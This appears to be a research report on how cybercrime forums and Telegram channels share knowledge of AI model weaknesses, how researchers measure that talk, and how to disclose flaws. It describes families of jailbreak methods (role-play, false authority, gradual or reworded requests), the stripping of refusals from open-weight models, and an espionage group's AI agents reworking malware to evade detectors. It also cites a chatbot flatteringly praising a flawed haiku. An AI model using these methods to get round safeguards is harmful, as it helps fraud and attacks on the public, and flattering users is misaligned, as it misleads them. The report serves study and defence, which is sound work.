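# How Criminal Communities Learn and Share Knowledge about AI Model Weaknesses, and When Researchers Should Disclose Them

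## Who these communities are and what they want to know about AI models

Online crime communities are groups of people who trade stolen data, tools and advice on forums and in messaging channels. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of that advice has been about AI models: which ones will help with a fraud, where their help goes wrong, and which automated checks a fraudster can get past. Safety researchers look for the same faults so that developers can fix them. A model weakness is any repeatable way that a model or its safeguards fail. If a researcher publishes one without warning the developer first, forum members can learn about it at the same time as the developer. The harm depends a good deal on what forum members already knew.

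### What members want to know

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get help that its safeguards should have blocked. For example, if a school's AI homework tutor is meant to give only hints, a pupil who gets the full solution by claiming to be the teacher has jailbroken it. The trick is worth sharing if it works repeatedly and for other pupils. Some jailbreaks yield only one narrow answer, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful help.

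Other weaknesses are ordinary errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of a chatbot that is asked for its opinion of a haiku, calls it lovely and misses that the last line is a syllable too long. On crime forums, similar errors show up as code that does not run, and members mostly treat them as a nuisance. Criminals can also exploit errors in other people's models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how underground forums have taken up AI, mentions early reports of people who talked business chatbots into handing over data or free services. The study found almost no discussion of this on the forums themselves, beyond comments on news stories.

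A detection limit is a kind of AI-made content or automated behaviour that a detection system fails to recognise. A detector built on student essays might miss a machine-written birthday poem. Detectors of AI-made content have only limited success, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and people can forge or remove watermarks, the faint patterns that some generators leave in a picture, recording or text. If the system at fault is a bank's identity check or a social network's bot filter, the bank or the network has to fix it, and the company that built the AI model can do little.

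Members discuss some of these topics more than others. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, read 163 forum conversations about malicious uses of AI from the first seven months of 2025. Getting round safeguards made up 12.8% of the material they coded, making the best criminal use of commercial models 8.8%, and getting into paid services for free 2.8%. Doubts about whether AI was useful for crime made up 8.8%. Worries about security made up 3.2%, because experienced members assumed that AI companies read what users type and cooperate with the police. These percentages measure only what members discuss on the forums, and Dupont and colleagues warn that members may keep their most valuable knowledge out of open view. A weakness that nobody mentions may therefore be unknown, or it may be too useful to share.

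### How safeguards work, and why downloaded models differ

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and the developer uses several layers of safeguards to keep it from giving harmful help. Engineers call this stacking of imperfect layers defence-in-depth. Developers may filter dangerous material out of the training data. They reward answers that human raters approve of, and they train the model on known jailbreaks so that it learns to refuse them. Once the model is in use, safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, can check each request and each answer. Developers also monitor accounts over time, because a filter that checks one message at a time will miss a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking steps.

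A forum member who reports that a jailbreak works may have bypassed only some of the safeguards. Even if the model answers, the developer may still close the account a week later.

The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a series that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reported that skilled attackers bypassed AI models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have roughly a 7% chance of success. They probably are not, since attackers learn from refusals, but the calculation gives a rough sense of how much repeated attempts help. Success rates for a related attack, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read), fell during 2025.

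The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers can train a model only against failures that someone has already found. One crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, which developers can use for this training. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately also gives the developer an example to train against.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are available for anyone to download and run. A user who runs their own copy can leave out the classifiers, has no account for the developer to monitor, and can undo the model's refusals with a little further training on harmful examples. The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people adopt it. Sites that distribute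 a model can take it down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

Some protections still work after someone downloads a model. Removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing hostile retraining than defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may also lose useful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of open-weight models and found that it generally did not cover resistance to tampering or tests of it.

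Criminals do not automatically prefer offline models. Hughes and colleagues saw community members share well-established jailbreaks for these models, which stay vulnerable because they are "frozen in time." But the models were also slower, needed powerful hardware and generally did far worse work. At the end of 2025, the best of them trailed the leading closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so waiting for newer ones would partly solve the quality problem.

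### Where criminals talk

Open forums are the easiest communities to find and study because anyone can register. Newcomers ask questions, which established members answer or mock. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, describes forums as the main entry point for aspiring cybercriminals, who find tutorials and recruiters there. Some forums are on the ordinary web, and others are on the dark web, which visitors can reach only through anonymity software such as Tor.

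Elite forums, unlike those for beginners, admit people by invitation or after rigorous checks. Europol reports that users are moving from the old, well-known forums to smaller, invitation-only spaces. When a forum collapses, a successor appears within weeks, sometimes run by the same core people. This makes it harder to date a weakness by its first appearance on a forum, because the record breaks off on one forum and resumes on another, which may be closed to outsiders.

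According to Recorded Future (2020), a threat-intelligence company (one that gathers and analyses evidence about attackers for defenders), criminal forums grew out of a need to collaborate, while darknet markets arose because drug sellers and their customers wanted reviews and escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until delivery. The big general markets have been shrinking, and smaller ones now specialise in products such as stolen card data or access to hacked networks. New markets quickly replace those that close. One that opened in July 2025, shortly after several large ones had closed, immediately listed about 42,000 items and had almost 64,000 by the end of November.

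The messaging app Telegram is the easiest of these places to join. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues (2025) collected 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal communities there and looked at how sellers show that they are honest. Forums have stable names, reputations, escrow, members who vouch for newcomers, and moderators who settle disputes. There were fewer such signals on Telegram, although sellers did post proofs of delivery and endorsements. Without trust, a market tends to fill with stale data and tools that do not work, and Ricaldi and colleagues warn that intelligence from such a market may be of little use to defenders. An offer of a jailbreak in a Telegram channel is therefore weaker evidence that the jailbreak works than the same offer from a seller with a five-year reputation to lose.

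No person could read everything these communities post. In November 2025, Flare Systems, which supplied Dupont and colleagues with their data, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, as well as more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels.

Hacking communities and fraud communities want different things from AI, partly for cultural reasons. Hackers value skill, and Hughes and colleagues found them arguing over whether someone who lets a model write the code is a real hacker. AI use was still controversial in mid-2026 on the forums most devoted to coding. Members of fraud forums talk more like affiliate marketers, discussing traffic, conversions and sales metrics. Many of their schemes earn very little per victim or per web page, so they need volume, which makes detection more likely. They therefore care about what a platform's bot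 filter or a search engine's ranking system will detect.

Fraudsters also want to get past identity checks. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes a trade in deepfake services for defeating the remote checks that many digital platforms run on new customers. Rapid7 sells security products, so it has some incentive to make the threat look large. Hughes and colleagues found some discussion on the open forums of using deepfakes to verify accounts, but the talk of deepfakes in commercial fraud was largely speculative. They suspect that the more professional groups do this work privately.

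### Crime-as-a-service

Most people in the cybercrime economy build very little themselves. In the 1980s, a small number of skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools. Later, toolmakers began selling to people who didn't know how to use the tools, and others made a business of helping those customers. Eventually it paid better to sell the finished service. Under this model, called crime-as-a-service, customers rent an attack, a batch of fake accounts or a way into a company's network, and need little skill. Europol reports that seven Latvians arrested in October 2025 ran at least 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented out the phone numbers, which made it possible to create more than 49 million online accounts.

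AI fits into this economy most easily as a wrapper, a service that resells access to someone else's model under a new name, often with a jailbreak added. The buyer doesn't need to know the jailbreak, or even which model the service uses.

Most of the underlying knowledge comes from outside these communities. Hughes and colleagues, building on earlier criminology, argue that the underground lacks the money, skills and equipment for research, and that new classes of vulnerability rarely if ever start there. Academic researchers, security companies and governments discover them. Criminals are inventive in adapting other people's techniques for business. On one vetted forum, Dupont and colleagues found a member sharing an academic paper on a new jailbreaking method.

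This finding rests largely on forums that anyone can join, where a group that did its own research would have little reason to post the results. If the finding is broadly right, publication matters more than it would if criminals discovered everything themselves, because a forum's knowledge may start with a paper. Many papers still go unused, since older and simpler methods are often cheaper. Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by accessing it repeatedly, is well known to researchers but, as Hughes and colleagues note, hardly figures in real crime.

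### From ChatGPT to 2026

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, sellers were advertising "criminal chatbots" that supposedly had no safeguards. The best known was WormGPT. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of these products has declined since early 2024 and that members turned mostly to jailbreaking mainstream models. After late 2024, members grew frustrated because working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Open-weight models partly solved this problem. One was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and many forum users considered DeepSeek's safeguards lighter than those of American models. From January 2026, Anthropic's Claude spread through the underground as a coding assistant, as it did in the legitimate software industry, and was used mainly for generic programming. By June 2026, Rapid7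 described a market of wrappers, adapted open-weight models and stolen accounts on legitimate services, in which many offerings were short-lived or deceptive.

### Private, coordinated and public disclosure

People who find flaws in software have long disagreed about whom to tell, and the terms they use also apply to AI. The definitions in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* are a convenient starting point. They come from CERT/CC, an American centre that describes itself as the world's oldest coordinator of software vulnerabilities. In private disclosure, the researcher tells only the developer. CERT/CC classes this as "no disclosure" because the public never hears of the flaw, and notes that vendors sometimes prefer it. In immediate public disclosure, the researcher publishes everything at once, including a working demonstration, and gives the developer at most a day's warning.

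In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer privately first and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date. Until then, everyone who knows keeps quiet, a period called the embargo. The publication usually leaves out details that would let a reader repeat the attack, but if the two sides cannot agree on a date, the researcher may publish everything. CERT/CC favours coordination because users deserve to know about problems in what they use, but a hasty release exposes them before a remedy exists. Governments have also taken up the practice. In July 2026, American, Japanese and Dutch agencies were among the publishers of a joint guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, titled *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

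An embargo makes most sense when somebody can use the time to repair the flaw, as the developer of a hosted model can. It makes less sense for an open-weight model, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. It also makes less sense for a detection limit, which may affect dozens of banks that have no contact with the researcher.

CERT/CC reduces the disclosure process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which the finder keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". For a weakness in an AI model, the answers depend on who already knows about it, how soon others will learn of it, and how soon someone can fix it. A researcher seldom knows these things at the start.

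## Collecting forum evidence and reading its numbers

To learn whether criminals have already found a weakness, researchers can start by reading what criminals write to one another. Nobody can read all of it, so any figure for criminal interest in AI depends on which posts researchers collected, which they kept, and what they counted.

### From posts to evidence

Researchers first need access, which is easy to get on open forums, but vetted forums require a believable persona with a history of contributions. Academics can avoid building one by using an existing archive. Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses to researchers. Dupont and colleagues used Flare Systems' collection.

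These archives come from scraping, in which a program visits a forum's pages and copies the text. In the Flare data, a thread's date is the day Flare's software first found it, and replies posted after the copy was made may be missing. This hardly matters for a study of attitudes, but a date that is a week late could reverse a finding about whether a forum knew of a jailbreak before a paper described it.

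Hughes and colleagues then searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write software from a plain description). They also searched for "model" and "prompt", though these could match unrelated threads, such as one about a new phone model. They searched for "AI" only in capitals, presumably because the lowercase letters appear in words like "email". When one post matched, they kept the whole thread, since a reply like "that stopped working for me" means little without the question above it.

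After that, researchers filter out irrelevant material, then read and code the rest. Coding means attaching labels to passages so that researchers can group and count them. One post might get the label "asks for a jailbreak" and another "doubts that AI is useful".

### The CrimeBB study

The keyword search found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. Hughes and colleagues then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, which left 97,895. Because this filter used only dates, the size of the cut doesn't show how many threads were off topic. The study also missed any discussion of ChatGPT that members added to an older thread, such as one from 2019, instead of starting a new one.

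The researchers drew three samples from the 97,895 threads: 300 random threads spread across dates and forums, 300 from across the groups that a topic model (a program that sorts texts by similarity of content) had found, and 2,603 that an AI classifier had picked out. Two people read and coded all 3,203 threads, and one of them also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

The topic model had trouble with new subjects. The researchers checked it on six forum boards devoted to AI, where the right answer was obvious, and it failed to place 43.7% of the threads in any topic. A topic also needed at least ten threads, so this method tends to overlook a weakness that only a few members have begun to discuss.

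The AI classifier was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that the researchers ran on their own machines for four days. They asked it to sort each thread into one of four kinds of discussion about AI-assisted coding and hacking, or into "other". It put 97.3% in "other". About 80% of the rest really were about AI and vibe coding, but the four finer labels were almost always wrong. A trial on 100 threads had looked acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had either of the two rarest labels, so the researchers only noticed the problem after the full run. They dropped the four labels and analysed all 2,603 remaining threads as a single group.

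The 80% figure measures precision, the share of the chosen threads that are relevant. It doesn't measure recall, the share of all relevant threads that the classifier found. If an archive has 1,000 relevant threads and a classifier picks 100 threads, of which 80 are relevant, its precision is 80% but it has missed 920 relevant threads. The classifier here seems to have had low recall too, since the random and topic samples contained uses of AI that were far more common on the forums than vibe coding but did not appear in the classifier's sample at all. The classifier's threads were longer, more detailed and more obviously about AI, and Hughes and colleagues warn that these threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture.

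The random sample corrects for that, but it is small. If 1 in 1,000 threads mentioned a particular weakness, the archive would contain about 98 such threads, and a random sample of 300 would still have roughly a 74% chance of including none of them. The study is therefore good evidence about what forum members commonly do with AI, but much weaker evidence that nobody on the forums knows a specific trick.

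The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. They read 575 of these closely, 548 of which the classifier had picked. The 2026 findings therefore depend more on a classifier biased toward talk about coding. This bias could have inflated one of the main findings, that Claude had spread as a coding assistant, but a separate count of product names also showed a rapid rise in threads about Claude in early 2026, so the finding probably holds. The bias would also have made changes in how fraudsters use AI easier to miss.

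### The Flare study

Dupont and colleagues typed a question about how people discuss AI and its malicious uses into Flare's search tool, rather than using a keyword list. The search returned 12,707 threads. They went through a short AI-written summary of each and kept 163, or 1.3%. These contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, from January to July 2025.

Most of the reduction came from three exclusion rules. The researchers left out threads about making sexual images, long lists of free AI tools, and schemes for automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked to them like scams aimed at other criminals. These exclusions made sense for a study of how an innovation spreads among cybercriminals, but they affect the figures. People who make sexual images of others also trade ways around safeguards, so the reported share of discussion about safeguards covers only the threads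 that remained.

The researchers coded the 163 threads by hand with sixteen labels, drawn mostly from a standard theory of how people decide to adopt an innovation. They also rated each thread's technical level as low (39.9%), medium (28.2%) or high (31.9%). These ratings describe threads, not individual people, so one expert among twenty beginners could raise a thread's rating. Four forums supplied 126 of the 163 threads, so the results mostly describe those four.

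An earlier evaluation of Flare's AI system found a precision of 90%. As with the CrimeBB classifier, this figure doesn't measure how much the system missed. Dupont and colleagues think that slang, particularly in languages other than English, could have made it miss relevant threads.

Both studies found that members mostly try to get round the safeguards of mainstream models and have a low opinion of purpose-built criminal chatbots. Because the studies used different archives, search methods and labels, these shared findings are stronger evidence than any single percentage in either.

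### What a percentage leaves out

Security companies have much larger collections, and they usually publish the results as a rate of growth. Imagine a company that adds more forums to its collection and so copies twice as many posts in the second year as in the first:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 10,000 | 20,000 | +100% |
| Posts that mention jailbreaks | 20 | 32 | +60% |
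| Share of all posts | 0.20% | 0.16% | −20% |
| People who wrote them | 15 | 12 | −20% |

The company could truthfully announce a 60% surge in talk about jailbreaks even though jailbreaks made up a smaller share of the conversation than before and fewer people were talking about them. One seller posting the same advertisement a dozen more times could account for the whole increase.

The threat-intelligence company KELA reported in its *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) that discussions of jailbreaking on crime forums rose 52% in 2024. Mentions increased from 2,747 in 2023 to 4,167 in 2024, or from between seven and eight a day to about eleven. Whether interest grew depends on how many posts KELA collected each year and how many people wrote them. The search terms also bias the comparison, because KELA counted posts that mentioned jailbreaks together with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Google did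 not release Gemini until December 2023, so that name could hardly appear in the 2023 count.

KELA also found that mentions of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT rose from 1,632 to 5,214. In the CrimeBB data, the number of threads about WormGPT never reached 25 at any one time. Both counts may be correct, since a thread can contain dozens of mentions and KELA also covers Telegram. A mention also isn't necessarily a sign of use. In one of KELA's examples, a ransomware group warned others that a seller of WormGPT was a fraud.

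Flashpoint, another threat-intelligence company, reports in *Navigating 2026's Converged Threats* (2026) that illicit discussions related to AI rose by 1,500% between November and December 2025. It calls 2026 "the era of agentic-based cyberattacks", meaning attacks in which an AI carries out a series of steps with little human help. The 1,500% figure covers all illicit discussions of AI, so the link to agentic attacks is Flashpoint's interpretation.

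Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* gives the underlying counts as about 362,000 discussions in November and roughly 6 million in December. It also gives a 2025 total of more than 1.5 billion, which can't be right if December was the peak, because twelve months at December's level would come to only 72 million. In the same article, Ian Gray, who runs Flashpoint's intelligence work, called the surge a meaningful signal but cautioned that criminals still had trouble joining the separate tools into one reliable process.

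It isn't clear what caused the jump. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, also describes a spike in December and January, and attributes it to models that five developers released in November and December. New releases give forum members something to test, but a sixteenfold rise in one month seems too large for that alone. Spam or a change in what Flashpoint collected could explain a good part of it.

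The midyear edition of Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes dense, repetitive advertising on messaging platforms, which makes spam a more plausible explanation. Flashpoint counted over 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in the first half of 2026, or about 3.7 million a month. If its counting method had not changed, the monthly average was almost 40% below December's total but still ten times November's. Whether these numbers show a rise or a fall therefore depends on the starting month.

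Another problem is comparing shares across studies. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) describes its sample as more than 7,400 posts from underground forums and Telegram channels that refer to AI models and tools. More than 77% of them were about getting round the restrictions on public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and about 1% were about using AI across a whole attack. Dupont and colleagues put the share for getting round safeguards at 12.8%, but they spread their material over sixteen labels. BI.ZONE's three shares add up to about 100%, so there seems to have been no separate category for posts that doubted AI or worried about the police. Because of this difference in categories, the two figures can't be meaningfully averaged, and the gap between them doesn't show that interest in jailbreaks grew sixfold in a year.

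Simple arithmetic can make a vendor's claim more useful. Group-IB's *Weaponised AI Is Powering the Fifth Wave of Cybercrime* reports almost as many posts about jailbreak services and instructions in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2024. The monthly rate therefore rose by a little under a third, which is steady growth but much less than the word "wave" implies.

### Who posts, and who keeps quiet

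Most of these companies have the same commercial incentive as Rapid7 to make a threat look large. Academics can exaggerate too. Dupont and colleagues mention a report from MIT's business school which claimed that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, and which security practitioners quickly debunked. A vendor's raw counts can still be useful, and KELA's two yearly totals are more informative than the headline based on them.

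Some forum posts come from police officers and company analysts, who join under false identities and have to contribute regularly to keep their cover. Nobody knows how many posts they write. An analyst who asks for a jailbreak to seem authentic may add to the demand that another company's analyst then reports. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could go further by flooding markets with bogus AI products and planting stories about criminals whose AI tools gave them away. This might well slow criminals down, but it would also contaminate the record that researchers rely on.

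Other posts come from chatbots. Hughes and colleagues found that members used chatbots to write long, generic explanations to build their reputations, and that some forums had introduced their own chatbots. A keyword search can't separate these posts from those based on a member's own experience.

Forum evidence can also miss knowledge that members withhold. Hughes and colleagues argue that a discovery of real value would normally lead to tools, guides and services being sold visibly. This argument is good for products that earn more with more customers, but it is weaker for a jailbreak, because the model's developer may fix one that becomes well known.

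Even a fall in discussion is hard to interpret. Talk about using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked soon after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the decline was a sign of success, because members had worked out methods together, settled on them, and had less left to ask.

In its midyear report, Flashpoint also describes a "visibility gap" that arises because criminals increasingly run AI models on their own machines. These criminals no longer need to ask for help in public or buy access from a forum seller, so they leave fewer traces for outsiders to find. Running a model locally also leaves no account records with a developer, the other main source of evidence.

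The mechanism is real, but its size is hard to establish because the evidence for it is partly a lack of visible posts. Flashpoint also sells access to closed communities, and in the same report it recommends that kind of intelligence as the remedy. The fall in posts since December fits a move to private channels and the end of a burst of spam equally well. BI.ZONE still found forum posts from developers looking for specialists to train uncensored models, so at least some of this work remained visible in 2026. For now, a quiet forum is weaker evidence that criminals lack knowledge than it was in 2023, though nobody can say how much weaker.

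### What AI developers see

Companies that run hosted models can see what an account asked for and what the model did, whatever the account's owner says elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators follow up leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, work out what the user was doing and, where possible, who the user was, and then ban the account. Because some leads come from outside the company, a developer's report and a vendor's report may come from the same tip and so may not independently confirm each other.

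Account records can show things that no group would post. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used fake personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The users asked ChatGPT to write code that automated their logins and to polish internal reports on how they kept the operation secret. The September edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware when it was detected, so the group learned about detection limits continuously without asking anyone on a forum.

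Anthropic says these cases are the most notable it found and are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a larger analysis and comes closer to a representative sample. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop attack tools, while only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

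That rise has the same weakness as the vendors' percentages. The 832 accounts are only those for which Anthropic knew enough to classify the techniques used, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. If investigators get better at spotting the most dangerous users, those users will make up a larger share of banned accounts even if there are no more of them than before. The sample probably also leaves out people who used Claude only for fraud, because it was limited to violations of the rules on cyber activity.

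The developers' evidence seems to conflict with the forum studies on whether AI helps unskilled attackers. Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who already had skills and did little for beginners. These findings describe different groups, since Anthropic's cases show what some users achieved with a leading model and the forums show what is common among people who talk in public. Researchers should therefore take the cases as proof that something is possible and use the forums to judge whether it has become ordinary. Neither source gives a reliable count of the people who fall between these groups.

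Each developer also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that they may use different companies' models at different stages. The person using an account is not always its owner. In one of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole a victim's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A report based on the accounts a developer caught can provide very little information about the accounts it missed.

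The best evidence that a particular jailbreak has spread would be a forum thread in which someone claims it works, followed by the developer seeing unrelated accounts try it. An outside researcher can find the thread but usually has to ask the developer about the accounts.

### Ethical rules

Research on people normally requires their consent, which researchers can't obtain from thousands of anonymous forum members. The British Society of Criminology's guidelines allow researchers to study a community without consent when it is publicly accessible and the study looks at collective patterns rather than individuals. Both academic teams had approval from a university ethics committee. A study that identified forum members could do real harm, because membership of a crime forum doesn't prove that someone has committed a crime, and much of what members write is ordinary conversation.

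Hughes and colleagues did not name the forums or try to identify anyone, and they altered every quotation. They kept the data on an encrypted server and ran their AI classifier locally, so no posts went to an outside company. Dupont and colleagues replaced usernames but named the forums and dated the quotations. These details make their work easier to check but also make the forum users easier to find.

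Researchers also need protection, because they may come across disturbing material or face retaliation. Hughes and colleagues had mental health support available. Flashpoint advises investigators to work from isolated systems that nobody can trace to their employer, because criminals monitor who visits their sites.

A paper that quotes a working jailbreak gives it to every reader, including those who would never have found the forum. It is safer to describe the general kind of method in the paper and keep the original text in a controlled archive. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's licences allow other academics to get the posts and check the findings without making the posts available to the general public.

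## Identifying what hacking forums know about jailbreaks and model failures

A forum post about AI may offer a way around a model's safeguards, an opinion about which model refuses least, a complaint about bad output, or advice on running a model at home. Some of these are much more useful to an attacker than others, because a working jailbreak immediately gives readers a new ability, while a complaint mostly helps them decide what not to try.

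### How common each kind is

Dupont and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown. Their percentages are shares of all the labels they attached to the material, not of threads. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.4%, so they probably used 250 labels, or about one and a half per thread.

| What members discussed | Share of labels | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of mainstream AI | 24.4% | 61 |
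| – getting round safeguards | 12.8% | 32 |
| – making the best use of commercial models | 8.8% | 22 |
| – stolen or free access | 2.8% | 7 |
| The market for criminal AI tools | 22.8% | 57 |
| Concerns about AI | 17.6% | 44 |
| New criminal uses of AI | 15.2% | 38 |
| Curiosity and general discussion | 12.0% | 30 |
| Tutorials and learning | 8.0% | 20 |

About a fifth of the 163 threads dealt with bypassing safeguards, if no thread got the same label twice. Some other categories were very small, and seven more threads about stolen accounts would have roughly doubled that category.

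The mix also varies between forums. The security company Sophos has reviewed several since 2023. Its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, from January 2025, describes an English-language forum for stolen data where posts about AI were mostly jailbreaks, tutorials and hacked ChatGPT accounts. A prominent Russian-language forum had fewer than 150 posts about language models in a year, compared with more than 1,000 about cryptocurrency.

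### What members know about jailbreaks

Most of the jailbreaking threads that Dupont and colleagues read gave instructions, either as general principles or as prompts ready to paste. The methods belong to a few broad families. In role-play, the user asks the model to act as a character with no rules. In false authority, the user claims to have permission, for example as a security tester. Users also approach a forbidden subject gradually, or reword a request until the model accepts it. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a review of forum posts from the first months of 2026, lists much the same families.

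These families were already public in November 2023, when Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* noted that jailbreaks on four forums also circulated on social media, YouTube and dedicated websites. It found little evidence that criminals had invented better ones, despite their experience.

People can know about a family of jailbreaks without having a version that works. Every pupil may know that posing as a teacher can fool the homework tutor, but only a few will know which wording fools it this week. A researcher who has found a new role-play jailbreak can safely assume that forum members know about role-play, but not that they have this particular version. The developer's fix may depend on whether they do.

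One forum member quoted by Hughes and colleagues described jailbreaking as social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) with an AI as the target. If other members share this view, it would help explain why jailbreaking is so popular among people who can't write much code, since a fraudster already knows how to win someone's confidence. But simple persuasion seems to be working less well. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks became increasingly elaborate in 2026, and some now involve more than one model.

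### Which models members call permissive

In the study by Dupont and colleagues, ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legally available AI, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11 and Gemini in 6. These counts measure attention, which a model can attract because it is easy to misuse, because it is good, or because it is well known.

Members described DeepSeek as more willing to comply with forbidden requests, and one said Grok 3 had no restrictions. They often called Claude resistant. One member offered to pay for a Claude jailbreak, and another cited the developer's own reward for finding one, which he put at $15,000 to $20,000, as a sign of how hard it was.

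Dupont and colleagues warn readers not to treat these opinions as measurements: "we make no claims about these models ourselves". To compare two models fairly, a tester would have to send both the same requests, allow the same number of attempts and judge the answers by the same standard. Forum members do none of this. Some ran DeepSeek on their own computers, where it had none of the filters that a hosted service can add, and compared it with the hosted version of ChatGPT. When a member says that a model produced a fraud method on request, it doesn't follow that the method would work.

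The opinions also go out of date. These are from the first seven months of 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models they describe. They still help predict which models members will try first. If a researcher finds a jailbreak for a model that forums already call permissive, many other people are probably testing it at the same time.

### What members say about failures

Most complaints about reliability concern code. The sceptics in the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied said that AI-written code was full of mistakes, and that models used software functions that didn't exist and lost track of what the user was trying to build. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a 2026 review by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a Russian-language thread about why nobody had built a capable "AI hacker" yet. Members blamed invented facts, the cost,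 and the limited amount of text that a model can process at once.

How much these errors matter depends on the user. Hughes and colleagues found that AI did little for beginners, partly because someone who doesn't know which part of the code has failed will struggle to ask the model to fix it. The models could be very good at generic tasks. One member spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading emails, none of which did what he wanted, then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt.

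A forum member in the study by Dupont and colleagues said malicious code is harder for models to write because they produce code similar to what they have seen before, and malware authors need new ideas. He added that he might just be trying to protect his job, which is a good reason to discount some of these complaints. Skilled members lose status and income if beginners can do their work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* mentions a forum user who complained that AI would take money from malware developers and make criminal products worse.

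Complaints with technical detail deserve more weight than general ones. In one thread from Sophos's second review, a prominent member listed specific errors in another user's malware and accused him of misleading beginners with ChatGPT code that didn't work. Other readers could check the code for those errors. A post that only says "AI is useless for this" may reflect a limit of the model, an old version, or a badly worded request.

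The complaints have changed over time. In 2023, Sophos saw unskilled users who couldn't understand the errors in the code they were given. Newcomers still complained in 2026, but Hughes and colleagues also saw many more complaints about technical debt, the problems that build up when people write code quickly and then have to maintain it. Members also announced finished projects and then failed to make money from them. These problems only arise if the code runs, so the models had probably improved a good deal, even though members sounded as negative as before.

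Forum opinion is particularly weak evidence about models that members can't use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. The model could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks at the level of highly skilled human researchers. Sophos reports that some established forum members were sceptical and that others said company executives were overreacting. As far as anyone knows, none of them had tried the model.

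### The turn to open-weight and "uncensored" models

A member whose jailbreaks keep failing can switch to an "uncensored" model, which doesn't refuse. This is usually an open-weight model that someone has altered to remove its refusals, either by training it further or by editing its internals directly. The term also covers models that never had safeguards.

ReliaQuest argues that forum members increasingly prefer these models, citing Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral as examples. All three are less capable than the leading hosted models, but they offer predictable behaviour and privacy, and no company can end the session. Some threads just collect and rank uncensored models. Others sell access to people who don't want to install anything. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes one such subscription service.

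The largest study of the supply of uncensored models is *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). It covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, which had about 700,000 language models by June 2024. Because testing each one would have taken far too long, the researchers started from 1,218 models they already knew to be uncensored and mapped how 17,104 models and their training data derived from one another. A model trained from an uncensored parent on harmful data, for instance, is very likely to be uncensored too. This method identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested 84 of these, picked at random, and all were uncensored.

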